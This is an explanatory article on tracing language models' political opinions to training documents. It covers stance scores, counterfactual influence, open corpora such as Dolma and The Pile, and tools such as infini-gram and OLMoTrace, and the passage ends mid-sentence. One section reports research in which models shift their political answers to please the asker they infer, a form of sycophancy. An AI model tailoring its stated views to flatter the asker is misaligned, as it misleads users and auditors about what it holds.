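# Tracing a language model's opinions to specific training documents

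## What it means to trace an opinion to a document

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, and they take sides on contested questions. A model made to agree or disagree with the statement that the rich pay too much tax will usually lean one way. Tracing that lean means finding the training texts responsible for it. Methods that attempt this are called training data attribution, and they assign training examples a share of responsibility for a model's behavior. The behavior to be explained, such as one answer to one political question, is called the query.

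Claiming that a document is responsible for a model's opinion requires testable definitions of "opinion" and "responsible". A model may not have opinions in the sense that a voter does, and a text can resemble a model's answer without having caused it. Both definitions depend on how a model learns.

### How a model learns from text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. The loss for that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 gives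 a loss of 1.39.

At each step the training program takes a batch of text and computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. It then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The program repeats this step for a great many batches. The finished parameters are the sum of a huge number of small changes, and the size and direction of each change depended on the earlier ones. The parameters don't record which document caused which part of the total change, so attribution requires research rather than a simple lookup.

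Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection, the corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. An opinion that a chatbot expresses may have come from any of these stages, so an attribution method that covers only the pretraining corpus can miss its source.

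### An opinion as a number

In tracing, an opinion is a stance score, which measures how strongly a model favours one side of a question, averaged over many wordings of that question. This definition does not require the model to believe anything.

One way to get the number is to read it from the model's probabilities. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, give a model a statement and a set of labelled answers, stop where the answer would begin, and read the probability of each label. They discard all other tokens and rescale the label probabilities to add up to one. The model generates no text, so random sampling doesn't affect the result.

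Take the statement "The government should raise the minimum wage", and suppose that the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.60 and "disagree" a probability of 0.30, with the last 0.10 scattered over other tokens. The score for this wording is

ln(0.60 / 0.30) = ln 2 = 0.69

A score of zero would mean no lean, and a negative score would mean a lean towards disagreement. Rescaling both probabilities by the same factor doesn't affect the score, because their ratio stays the same. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so swapping the two probabilities gives a score of −0.69.

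The log ratio of the probabilities a model gives to two opposing answers doesn't show how much probability it gives to other replies. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 give the same log ratio, 0.69, as 0.6 and 0.3, but they leave 91% for other replies, perhaps a refusal to take sides. This matters for assistants, which can give neutral answers more often than base models do. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked base models and their post-trained versions for their stance on posts by politicians from 23 countries. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and from none to 11.4% for Meta's Llama. A stance score therefore needs a second figure for the probability outside the two sides.

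If the statement is negated to "The government should not raise the minimum wage," a model that responded only to the content would swap its probabilities, giving "agree" 0.30 and "disagree" 0.60. If the model instead gives "agree" 0.50 and "disagree" 0.35, the raw score is ln(0.50 / 0.35) = 0.36. Agreement now counts against raising the minimum wage, so the recoded score is −0.36. The model therefore scores as a supporter of a higher minimum wage under the original wording and as an opponent under the negated one.

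Let c be the model's lean on the content and b its habit of choosing "agree" whatever the statement. The original wording gives c + b = 0.69, and the negated wording gives b − c = 0.36 before recoding, so b is about 0.52 and c about 0.17. Three quarters of what looked like a political position was therefore the habit of choosing "agree". Averaging the two recoded scores, 0.69 and −0.36, cancels b and gives the same 0.17, which is why we average over wordings that point in opposite directions.

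*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this kind of decomposition to a question without political content, namely when a model judges an action to be wise. Scores held up better when the question was rephrased in the same direction than when it was reversed. The measured threshold stayed positive in at least 15 of 16 models under each of five same-direction rephrasings, but only seven of the 16 kept their sign under all three reversed wordings. Some models answered "no" to both the original question and its reverse.

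These habits also differ in direction from model to model. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in several languages for the human tendency to say yes to survey questions, and found that they leaned towards "no". Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 Swiss referenda to leading models. Grok voted No on 45 of them and a Mistral model on 40. Neither model's rate of No votes differed significantly between proposals where Yes was the progressive vote and proposals where Yes was the conservative one. Yet Osman and colleagues found that one model, DictaLM, never opposed a post from any political group. A questionnaire with an uneven mix of statements can make any of these habits look like an ideology.

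### How far the score moves

Most measurements of political lean have used questionnaires. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 propositions to place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued against taking a single run of the test at face value. They wrote ten near-identical versions of the opening question, for instance replacing "opinion" with "view", and changed nothing else. Mistral 7b contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". When the researchers asked for a short opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, 23 propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5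 went from majority agreement to majority disagreement, and none went from disagreement to agreement.

Those models are now old, but later work has measured the instability more carefully and still finds it in newer ones. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, option order and framing for each model and condition. Changing the language alone often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on an axis that runs from −10 to +10. Option order can have a larger effect. A model that always picked the first answer in the standard list would score +4.36 on the social axis, well into authoritarian territory, whatever the propositions were. Debevc and colleagues remove this artefact by reversing the labels and the order and averaging the results. They also found that always taking the most probable token,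 the usual way to make answers repeatable, gives a false impression of stability, because the model's uncertainty then appears as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), a one-line clarification of the answer scale changed both the size and the direction of the measured split between political groups.

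The asker's apparent identity affects a model's answers more than any of this. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models survey questions from the Pew Research Center and varied one introductory sentence about who was asking. Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When the models were told nothing about the asker and were asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democrat-coded option 75% of the time.

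Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly measures how a model adjusts its answers to suit the researcher it infers is asking. The expected-answer result supports them. Their other main argument, that models that leaned further left at the start moved further right for the conservative asker, is weaker. The correlation is 0.80, but there are only six models, and the shift is measured from each model's starting point, so models that all ended up in roughly the same place would show the same correlation whatever the mechanism. Their finding that the score stays roughly the same among askers who declare no politics may be more useful for tracing opinions. An asker who claimed to be an academic auditor changed the share by no more than five percentage points, and in a smaller check, a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American" also moved the answers very little compared with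 the Republican.

Published studies disagree about how much of the variation in expressed opinions comes from the model and how much from the prompt. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) attributes 88–96% of the variance in political scores to the framing in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, and under 3% to which model is answering. Barmettler cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) in which model identity explains over 90% and phrasing under 2%. The two results can both be right, because a share of variance depends on how widely the experimenters vary each factor, and a prompt that pushes a model towards an ideology is a far stronger treatment than replacing a word with a synonym.

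Averages over many items tend to vary less than the individual items. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) led eight models through twenty role-play scenarios with mounting pressure to take a side. No model's overall score moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last, though the spread across paraphrases grew in the later stages. Debevc and colleagues found that the largest Gemma model, averaged over all those formats and languages, gave libertarian-left answers to about 70% of propositions, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so something about that model persists through the rewordings.

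But it persists only across questions of the same type. Barmettler gave the same models a 75-question Swiss voting-advice questionnaire as well as the referenda. On the questionnaire, they agreed most with parties of the left. On the referenda, when given the government's official summary, most agreed best with parties of the centre. A model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its direction in the referenda, although eight models are too few to rule out a modest link, and the questionnaire offered four answer options while the referenda offered two. A model's written replies can also differ from its multiple-choice answers. In a test of 2,000 cases on one Gemma model, Osman and colleagues found that the answers to at least four of five multiple-choice wordings agreed in 73% of cases. Among those cases, the multiple-choice answer, a written reply and a written comment expressed the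 same stance in only 48.9%. Some of that gap comes from lukewarm replies that are hard to classify, rather than from reversals.

In the minimum-wage example, negating the statement moved the recoded score by 1.05. Suppose that deleting some document from the corpus would move it by 0.02. The wording then affects the score about fifty times as much as the document does, and a researcher who uses only one wording is explaining an accident of phrasing. If rewording shifts the score more than any document does, the score from a single wording is too unstable to attribute to particular documents.

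Giving the same wording to a model trained with a document and to one trained without it shows the document's effect, but that effect may be limited to that wording. For example, a document might raise a model's measured support for the minimum wage when the model is asked about a statement, but lower it when the statement is negated. The document has then made the model more likely to say "agree" without changing its stance on the minimum wage. To trace an opinion to a document, researchers must therefore show that the document's effect keeps the same direction across wordings, and state the range of wordings, formats and askers over which they averaged the effect.

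### Three claims about a text

People who say that training data is "responsible" for a model's answer are usually making one of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Text like this is in the corpus.
2. The corpus and the model agree.
3. The model would answer differently without the text.

A search can show that a text is in the training corpus. To show that the model agrees with the corpus on a question, researchers have to classify the relevant documents by the side they take and compare the balance with the model's stance score. To show that the model's answer depends on the text, they have to change the training data or credibly estimate what a change would do.

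A model can share an opinion with a document in its training corpus, and with most of the corpus, without depending on that document. Suppose a housing blog published a post in 2015 arguing that cities should cap rents, and years later a developer trains a model on a corpus that includes it. The model's stance score on rent caps, averaged over forty wordings, is +0.70 in favour. When asked for its reasons, the model reproduces a sentence from the post nearly word for word. The corpus also holds 50,000 other documents about rent caps, two thirds of them in favour. The developer then deletes the post and retrains the model from scratch. The score is still +0.70, because thousands of other documents make the same case.

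The post had no measurable effect on the stance, despite the near-quotation, but the corpus as a whole may still have had one. If the developer deleted every document in favour of rent caps, the score might well fall sharply, because an opinion can depend on the corpus without depending on any particular document. The score might also barely change, if the stance came from post-training, where the people who rated the model's replies happened to like rent caps. The agreement between corpus and model would then be a coincidence, and counting documents would not reveal that.

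### Counterfactual influence and the cost of measuring it

The third claim has a precise form. The counterfactual influence of a document is how much a behaviour would change if developers removed the document and trained the model again. For a stance score S, a corpus D and a document z:

influence of z = average S after training on D − average S after training on D without z

A positive value means that the document pushed the score up. The definition uses averages because the parameters start from random values and the documents are presented in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models and scores. When z is a single document and everything else stays the same, the quantity is the leave-one-out effect. The same definition applies to a group of documents, such as all the articles from one newspaper, but the group's effect need not equal the sum of its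 members' effects. For example, if a corpus contains two copies of an influential essay, removing either copy may change nothing, while removing both changes the score a lot.

One could apply this definition directly by deleting one document, retraining the model, measuring the score, restoring the document and repeating the process for every other document. This is infeasible for a large corpus. If a model took one day to train on a billion documents, retraining it once for each document would take a billion days, or about 2.7 million years, running one at a time. Large models take far longer than a day to train and use thousands of processors.

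Random variation between training runs makes this harder. Suppose that the stance score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a document's true effect is 0.001, which may be generous for one page in a billion. To reduce the uncertainty of the difference to half the effect, a researcher would need about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it. The runs on the full corpus could be reused for every document, but each document would need its own 20,000 runs without it. Retraining only once per document, even if somebody could pay for it, would mostly measure training noise.

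Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can add or remove thousands of documents at once, so that the effect exceeds the noise, and train only a few times. Or they can skip the retraining and estimate its result from gradients, with a formula called an influence function. These estimates are easiest to check against real retraining in small models, but the opinions of small models can be hard to measure. In the tests by Debevc and colleagues, the smallest model, a Gemma with one billion parameters, took the libertarian-left side of propositions exactly as often as chance would predict, so it had no recoverable lean to trace.

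## Open models and searching their training text for matches

Testing whether a document shaped a model's opinion requires the model's training text, which few developers publish. Most downloadable models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-weight, meaning the developer releases the finished parameters but keeps the training data private. Researchers can measure an open-weight model's stance score and compute its gradients, but they have no training documents to connect these to. A fully open release also includes the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

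With a model's training text, researchers can search for a phrase or count the documents on each side of a question. Checkpoints show when in training a stance appeared. With both the code and the data, researchers can remove documents and train again. They also need the base model to measure whether an opinion was there before post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba has released no base version of Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders can't make this measurement for that model.

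### Pythia and The Pile

The order of a model's training documents is rarely on record. To provide such a record, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the 16 models in *Pythia*, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained eight sizes on The Pile, a curated collection of English text, and the same eight on a copy without near-duplicates. On each dataset, all eight models received the same batches in the same order. The researchers saved each model 154 times, including ten times in the first 512 steps and then every 1,000 steps, and they supply software that rebuilds any batch.

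If a Pythia model's stance score changes between two consecutive regular checkpoints, a researcher can list the 2.1 billion tokens the model trained on in between. This narrows the search to about 0.7% of the 300 billion tokens in the whole run.

The Pile contains 334 billion tokens, so about a tenth of it was not used to train the models built on the full version. Because a text can be in a model's published corpus without having been used in training, Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count from the rebuilt batches rather than from the corpus.

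The Pythia paper also describes an experiment that repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from late checkpoints, with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. Another experiment compared how often a term appears in the corpus with how well the models did on tasks that involve it. The two were correlated only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after 65,000 steps, or 45% of training. A document count may therefore predict a larger model's behavior but not that of a smaller one trained on the same text.

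Pythia is less useful for studying opinions than for most other research because its models have had no post-training and the smaller ones may have no political lean to explain. Debevc and colleagues found no such lean in the one-billion-parameter Gemma model they tested.

### OLMo and its corpora

The largest fully open models with complete post-training records come mostly from a few non-profit and academic groups. One of these, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has built three generations of OLMo models. The first used *Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second, which has models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and thousands of checkpoints. The third, Olmo 3, came out in November 2025 with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

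Ettinger and colleagues built Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3, mainly from web pages. They began with 252.6 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and discarded spam, very short pages and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion pages, and removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. They also added scientific PDFs, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedias, and the resulting pool holds 9.31 trillion tokens.

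The model trained on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens drawn from this pool. To make the mix, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics, including politics, and 20 grades of quality. They then raised the share of science and software and repeated some of the best pages up to seven times. About three quarters of the mix still comes from the web, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%. The pool has 9.97 billion documents and the mix has 3.87 billion, counting repeats, so at least six in ten documents in the pool are absent from the mix. Finding an essay in the pool therefore doesn't show that the model trained on it, and a researcher who finds it in the mix still has to check how many times it appears.

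The 32-billion-parameter model trained on a shorter version of about 5.5 trillion tokens. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), an outside register of open releases, lists that version separately. The published mixes are reconstructions of what Ai2 sampled during training. Ettinger and colleagues say these reconstructions include every token the model trained on.

Midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining, uses a dataset of 100 billion tokens called Dolmino. More than half of these tokens are labeled "synthetic", meaning that programs, mostly other language models, wrote or rewrote the text. The synthetic text includes reasoning by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. This limits how far anyone can trace an opinion, even in a fully open model. If an opinion traces back to a passage that Gemini wrote, it can't be traced further, because Google has not published Gemini's training data.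 A further stage uses long documents, with 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

Post-training uses a collection called Dolci, which has separate datasets for supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. It also has separate versions for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Ai2 publishes the model from each stage, so researchers can put the same political question to each model and see which stage changed the answer.

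Retraining an open model is still expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the training time for the larger Think model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Training it once more without a certain newspaper, for comparison, would cost most of that again. They also publish a sample of about 150 billion tokens for experiments on smaller models.

Stanford's Marin, the Swiss AI initiative's Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 also come with their training data, but these corpora and Olmo's are not independent of each other. Ettinger and colleagues say that Dolma 3 draws on largely the same types of source as other open recipes, including SmolLM3's, and that some of the text is the same. Part of its web text comes directly from DCLM, an earlier public collection, and its mathematics and code come from FineMath and Stack-Edu, which Hugging Face made. Teams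 filter and weight this material differently, so the exact overlap is hard to quantify. If Olmo, Marin and SmolLM3 all lean the same way on rent control, that is weaker evidence about language models in general than the same agreement among models trained on three separately collected corpora.

### Restarting OLMo with invented facts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, ran an experiment that is impossible without a fully open release. They resumed training OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters from three points, after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored both the parameters and the optimiser, whose record of recent gradients affects the next steps. They then fed in the original data, but every 100 steps they replaced part of a batch with a passage of their own. Minjoon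 Seo, one of the team, explains in Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) that they needed most of the OLMo checkpoints and a copy of Dolma to add the passages to.

The passages described things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so the models could not have learned about them anywhere else. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, some ten times in different paraphrases, and some only once. Chang and colleagues then measured the log probability that the model gave to the right ending of a test sentence. Some test sentences copied the passage, some reworded it, and some could be completed only by combining several of its statements.

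After each appearance, the log probability jumped within a few steps and then sank as training continued on other text. To describe the sinking, they used the share of the gain that remained:

share retained = (log probability now − log probability before) / (log probability at peak − log probability before)

If a passage raised the log probability from −8 to −5 and it later fell to −7.1, the model would have retained 0.9 / 3, or 30%, of the gain. Verbatim repetition produced bigger jumps than paraphrase, but the models forgot faster, and after 2,000 steps both led to a similar level. The seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance than the smaller one. A later checkpoint gained no more than an earlier one.

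If opinions behave like these facts, an essay that appears once in training would have a small effect that fades, while a view repeated in different words would persist. But opinions may well behave differently, because Chang and colleagues chose invented facts so that each would have exactly one source, and no real political question has only one. The fading also doesn't establish that the last documents in training matter most, because Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training order made no difference to whether Pythia memorised it.

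Other researchers have used the open corpora to count names. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) describes work by Yuan He's team at Oxford, which tested pairs of sentences such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" and its reverse. Models accepted the sentence more readily when the more common name came first, and the team could check how common each name was by counting it in Dolma. This is a correlation, since nobody changed the counts and retrained the models. But it suggests that a model's preference between two equivalent wordings, which is noise in a stance score, may come from the corpus.

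Researchers can also combine the open training text with gradients. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that did this using influence functions to trace how a model reasons about people's beliefs and moral choices.

### An index that finds any phrase

Reading three trillion tokens to count a name takes far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus.

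Suppose that the whole corpus is "tax the rich not the poor". A suffix is the text from some position to the end, so this corpus has six suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

- not the poor (starts at word 4)
- poor (word 6)
- rich not the poor (word 3)
- tax the rich not the poor (word 1)
- the poor (word 5)
- the rich not the poor (word 2)

The suffix array is the list of starting positions: 4, 6, 3, 1, 5, 2. Suffixes that begin with the same phrase sit next to one another, whatever the length of the phrase. To count "the", a program finds the first and last entries whose suffixes start with it, here the fifth and sixth, and gets two. It finds each entry by binary search, checking the middle of the list and discarding half each time. About 40 halvings are enough for a trillion tokens.

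Infini-gram's index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the list. Liu and colleagues built the index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days on one machine. Counting how often a phrase occurs in it takes under 20 milliseconds on average. They also indexed Dolma, The Pile and the web corpus C4, bringing the total to five trillion tokens, and put a public search page online. A search can combine phrases, for example to find documents that contain either "minimum wage" or "wage floor" and also contain "job losses".

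One study measured how often new human writing matches training text, which gives a baseline for judging matches in a model's output. The researchers took human-written documents from outside the training part of The Pile and removed training documents that overlapped heavily with them. At over 90% of positions in the new documents, the four preceding tokens still appeared together somewhere in the training text. At half of the positions, at least the six preceding tokens did. People who had never seen the corpus often produced matches of six tokens, or four to five words, so a match of that length in a model's answer is no sign of copying.

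### From an answer to its matches

OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, applies this index to a whole answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The index covers every training stage, though post-training accounts for only 1.6 billion of those tokens.

The program first finds every stretch of the answer that occurs verbatim in the training data. A stretch may not cross the end of a sentence or begin or end inside a word, and the program drops any stretch that lies inside a longer match. For each position in the answer, the program looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in the sorted list. The longest match from that position must be with the entry just before or just after that place, so a single lookup finds it. Testing every possible stretch separately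 would take too long.

Most of these matches are ordinary phrases, so the second step keeps only the rare ones. The program scores each stretch by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A stretch of five common tokens, each making up one in 100 tokens of the corpus, scores 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. A stretch of three rare tokens, each making up one in 100,000, scores one in a million billion, so it ranks as more distinctive even though it is shorter. The program keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, which comes to 23 for an answer of 450 tokens.

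The program then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents, then ranks the documents by how well they fit the question and the answer. Liu and colleagues timed the search and retrieval on 98 conversations from their own institute. On a machine without graphics processors, these steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer, and the answers averaged 458 tokens.

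When Ai2 launched the tool in April 2025, it covered the 32- and 13-billion-parameter Instruct versions of OLMo 2 and a smaller model called OLMoE. Ai2 added the Olmo 3 family in November 2025, according to its announcement, *Olmo 3*. The method would work for any model, but only someone who has all the training data can build the index.

### Ranking with BM25

The ranking in the last step uses BM25, a keyword formula that search engines have relied on for decades and that researchers also use as a yardstick for influence functions. It adds up a score for each word that a document shares with the query. One common version first gives each word a weight:

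weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the word. In a collection of 200 documents, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of 0.002, and a word that occurs in 20 has a weight of 2.28. Each shared word then contributes

weight × 2.5f / (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × length / average length))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the document. In a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by only 2.17, so repeating a word soon stops helping. In a document twice as long, a single occurrence counts for 0.69, because a long document is more likely to contain any given word by accident. (The constants 1.5 and 0.75 are conventional, and users can change them.)

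In OLMoTrace, the collection for BM25 is only the set of documents retrieved for one answer, and the query is the user's question plus the answer. BM25 ignores word order and meaning, so an article arguing that the minimum wage should rise and one arguing that it should not can get almost the same score. The two articles share nearly all their rare words, and the word that separates them, "not", is so common that it carries hardly any weight.

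To check the ranking, Liu and colleagues had a person score the top five documents for each of 98 conversations, from 0 for a different topic to 3 for a direct match. In an early version of the tool, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. They then had GPT-4o do the scoring, after finding that its scores correlated with the person's at 0.73, and adjusted the tool until GPT-4o's averages reached 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. GPT-4o rated 55% of the top five documents as relevant, meaning a score of 2 or 3. That figure is probably a little high, since GPT-4o's scores also guided the adjustments. The scores measure only whether the topic matches, so an essay that contradicts the model's answer point by point would deserve a 3.

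Results can be much worse for a particular question. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) prompted Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and the output included the false claim that he worked at Anthropic. The tool matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about a different man, and none of the documents it showed were related to Willison. This is one trial, but the failure comes from the method of matching text, because the false claim was new and the words around it were stock phrases.

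### A political answer

Suppose someone asks a model whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and it answers yes. It gives two reasons: a higher minimum would lift working families out of poverty, and a legal minimum stops the only big employer in a town from taking advantage of staff who can't easily threaten to leave.

Suppose the stock phrase "lift working families out of poverty" occurs in 5,000 training documents, of which 3,000 favour a higher minimum wage and 2,000 oppose it. Some are campaign leaflets for the increase. Others are columns that quote the phrase to attack it, or speeches saying that tax credits would work better. The tool shows only ten of these documents, chosen at random. About one time in six, those ten will include more opponents than supporters, and a reader could wrongly conclude that most documents containing the phrase oppose the increase.

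The second reason is a textbook argument. Economists typically write that under monopsony, a dominant employer can hold wages below the value of what workers produce. The model's answer paraphrases this, so no distinctive stretch of it matches the textbooks. The search may find the phrase "threaten to leave" in pages about divorce and football transfers, yet the textbooks may be why the model favours the increase.

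A researcher who knows the argument can search for "monopsony" directly, but must first guess where the opinion came from. The index gives only a count, so someone still has to classify the matching documents by the side they take.

### What a match does not prove

In the OLMoTrace paper, Liu and colleagues write that users should not take the retrieved documents to have caused the answer, or treat them as evidence or citations for it. They also justify the method by the rule of thumb that training examples which share wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. The two statements are compatible, but the rule of thumb is an assumption that their relevance scores don't test. In its announcement of Olmo 3, Ai2 goes further than the paper supports, telling users that they can see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

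The best case for OLMoTrace is an error it helped to explain. Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, the post that introduced the tool, reports that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gives August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stops in December 2022. OLMoTrace matched the false date to examples in the post-training data, and Ai2 then removed such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. This was the right kind of next step because it changed the data instead of only searching it. But Ai2 doesn't report the larger model's answers, and a clean comparison would have required retraining the 13-billion-parameter model without those examples.

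## Comparing the politics of a corpus with the politics of the model

A phrase search doesn't show which side a document takes, so comparing a corpus's politics with a model's also requires labelling the documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They studied OLMo 2 in the first version of the paper, and in the current version they study the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2, which was trained on a web corpus called RefinedWeb, and the largest Pythia model, which was trained on The Pile. They chose these three because their training datasets overlap as little as possible.

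### Counting left and right documents

The labelling programs needed about a day on one graphics processor for 100,000 documents, so labelling all 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's training mix would take about a century. Ceron and colleagues therefore drew random samples, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through a corpus of any length. To draw 500,000 documents, the program keeps the first 500,000 it reads. It then adds each later document with probability 500,000/n, where n is the document's position in the corpus, and removes a randomly chosen document from the sample to make room. Every document has the same chance of being in the final sample.

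Two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, labelled each document as left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document left or right, that label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. "Neutral" covers both texts with no political content and political texts that take no side.

| Training text | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
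|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci, fine-tuning set | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci, preference set | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

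On average, 5.4% of documents in the pretraining and midtraining sets take a political side, compared with 2.5% in the two post-training sets. The partisan documents in the post-training sets are divided less evenly between the two sides.

These figures count documents, so a forum comment has the same weight as a book, whereas a model learns from tokens. The ratio also doesn't show the balance on any single issue, because the two sides tend to write about different things. Ceron and colleagues sorted the political documents by topic and found that the left-leaning ones dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones more with taxation, Christianity, gun laws and net neutrality. A corpus could therefore contain twice as many left-leaning documents overall and still be mostly right-leaning on guns.

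### Errors in the labels

Ceron and colleagues tested the labelling on 2,923 American news articles that human annotators had rated for slant. It correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it often marked the rest as neutral. At those rates, and ignoring false positives, a collection of 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning articles would appear to contain 118 and 75, so the ratio would appear to be 1.6 instead of 2.0. The gap was smaller on a second test set, drawn from OLMo's training text, at 89% for right-leaning text and 81% for left-leaning text. The researchers say they may therefore have underestimated the share of left-leaning text.

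The labelling models may share the political lean they are supposed to measure. Debevc and colleagues found that the largest Gemma 3 model leaned left, and Gemma 4 may too. If a left-leaning model treats mildly left-leaning articles as neutral, it will label too few documents as left, and the real imbalance will be larger than reported. The errors on the news articles fit that pattern, though they could have other causes.

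The share of neutral documents mistakenly given a political label is harder to estimate. Among the news articles, it was 14%. It must be much lower for ordinary web pages, since only 6% of the Dolma 3 sample received a political label, but it can't be measured with the second test set, which contained no neutral documents. If just 1% of neutral pages were mislabelled, they would make up about a sixth of the documents counted as political.

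To check the classifier, Ceron and colleagues matched documents' web addresses to 94 popular American news outlets. They classed an outlet as left-leaning if human annotators had rated more of its articles left than right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matched documents in Dolma 3, 85.9% in RefinedWeb and 79.9% in Dolmino. The estimate still depends on the classifier, although the researchers call it "classifier-free", because they included only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right. Also, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) count as left-leaning, so a corpus with the same number of documents from each outlet would give nearly the same result.

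### Eight scores for the corpus and eight for the model

The next step was to compare corpora and models on each of eight policy issues. Support for environmental protection, social welfare, a liberal society or an open foreign policy counts as left. Support for free-market economics, law and order, tight public finances or restrictive migration policy counts as right.

Ceron and colleagues tested the models on 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement has six forms: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a reversal. They paired each form with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers per combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement, or about 516,000 per model. A model's stance on an issue is its average answer, recoded for the direction of the statement, on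 a scale from −1 to +1. The negated and reversed forms cancel part of any habit of choosing "agree", but if all six forms count equally, a third of that habit would remain in a single statement's score, because four forms point one way and only two the other.

For the corpora, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The corpus's score is

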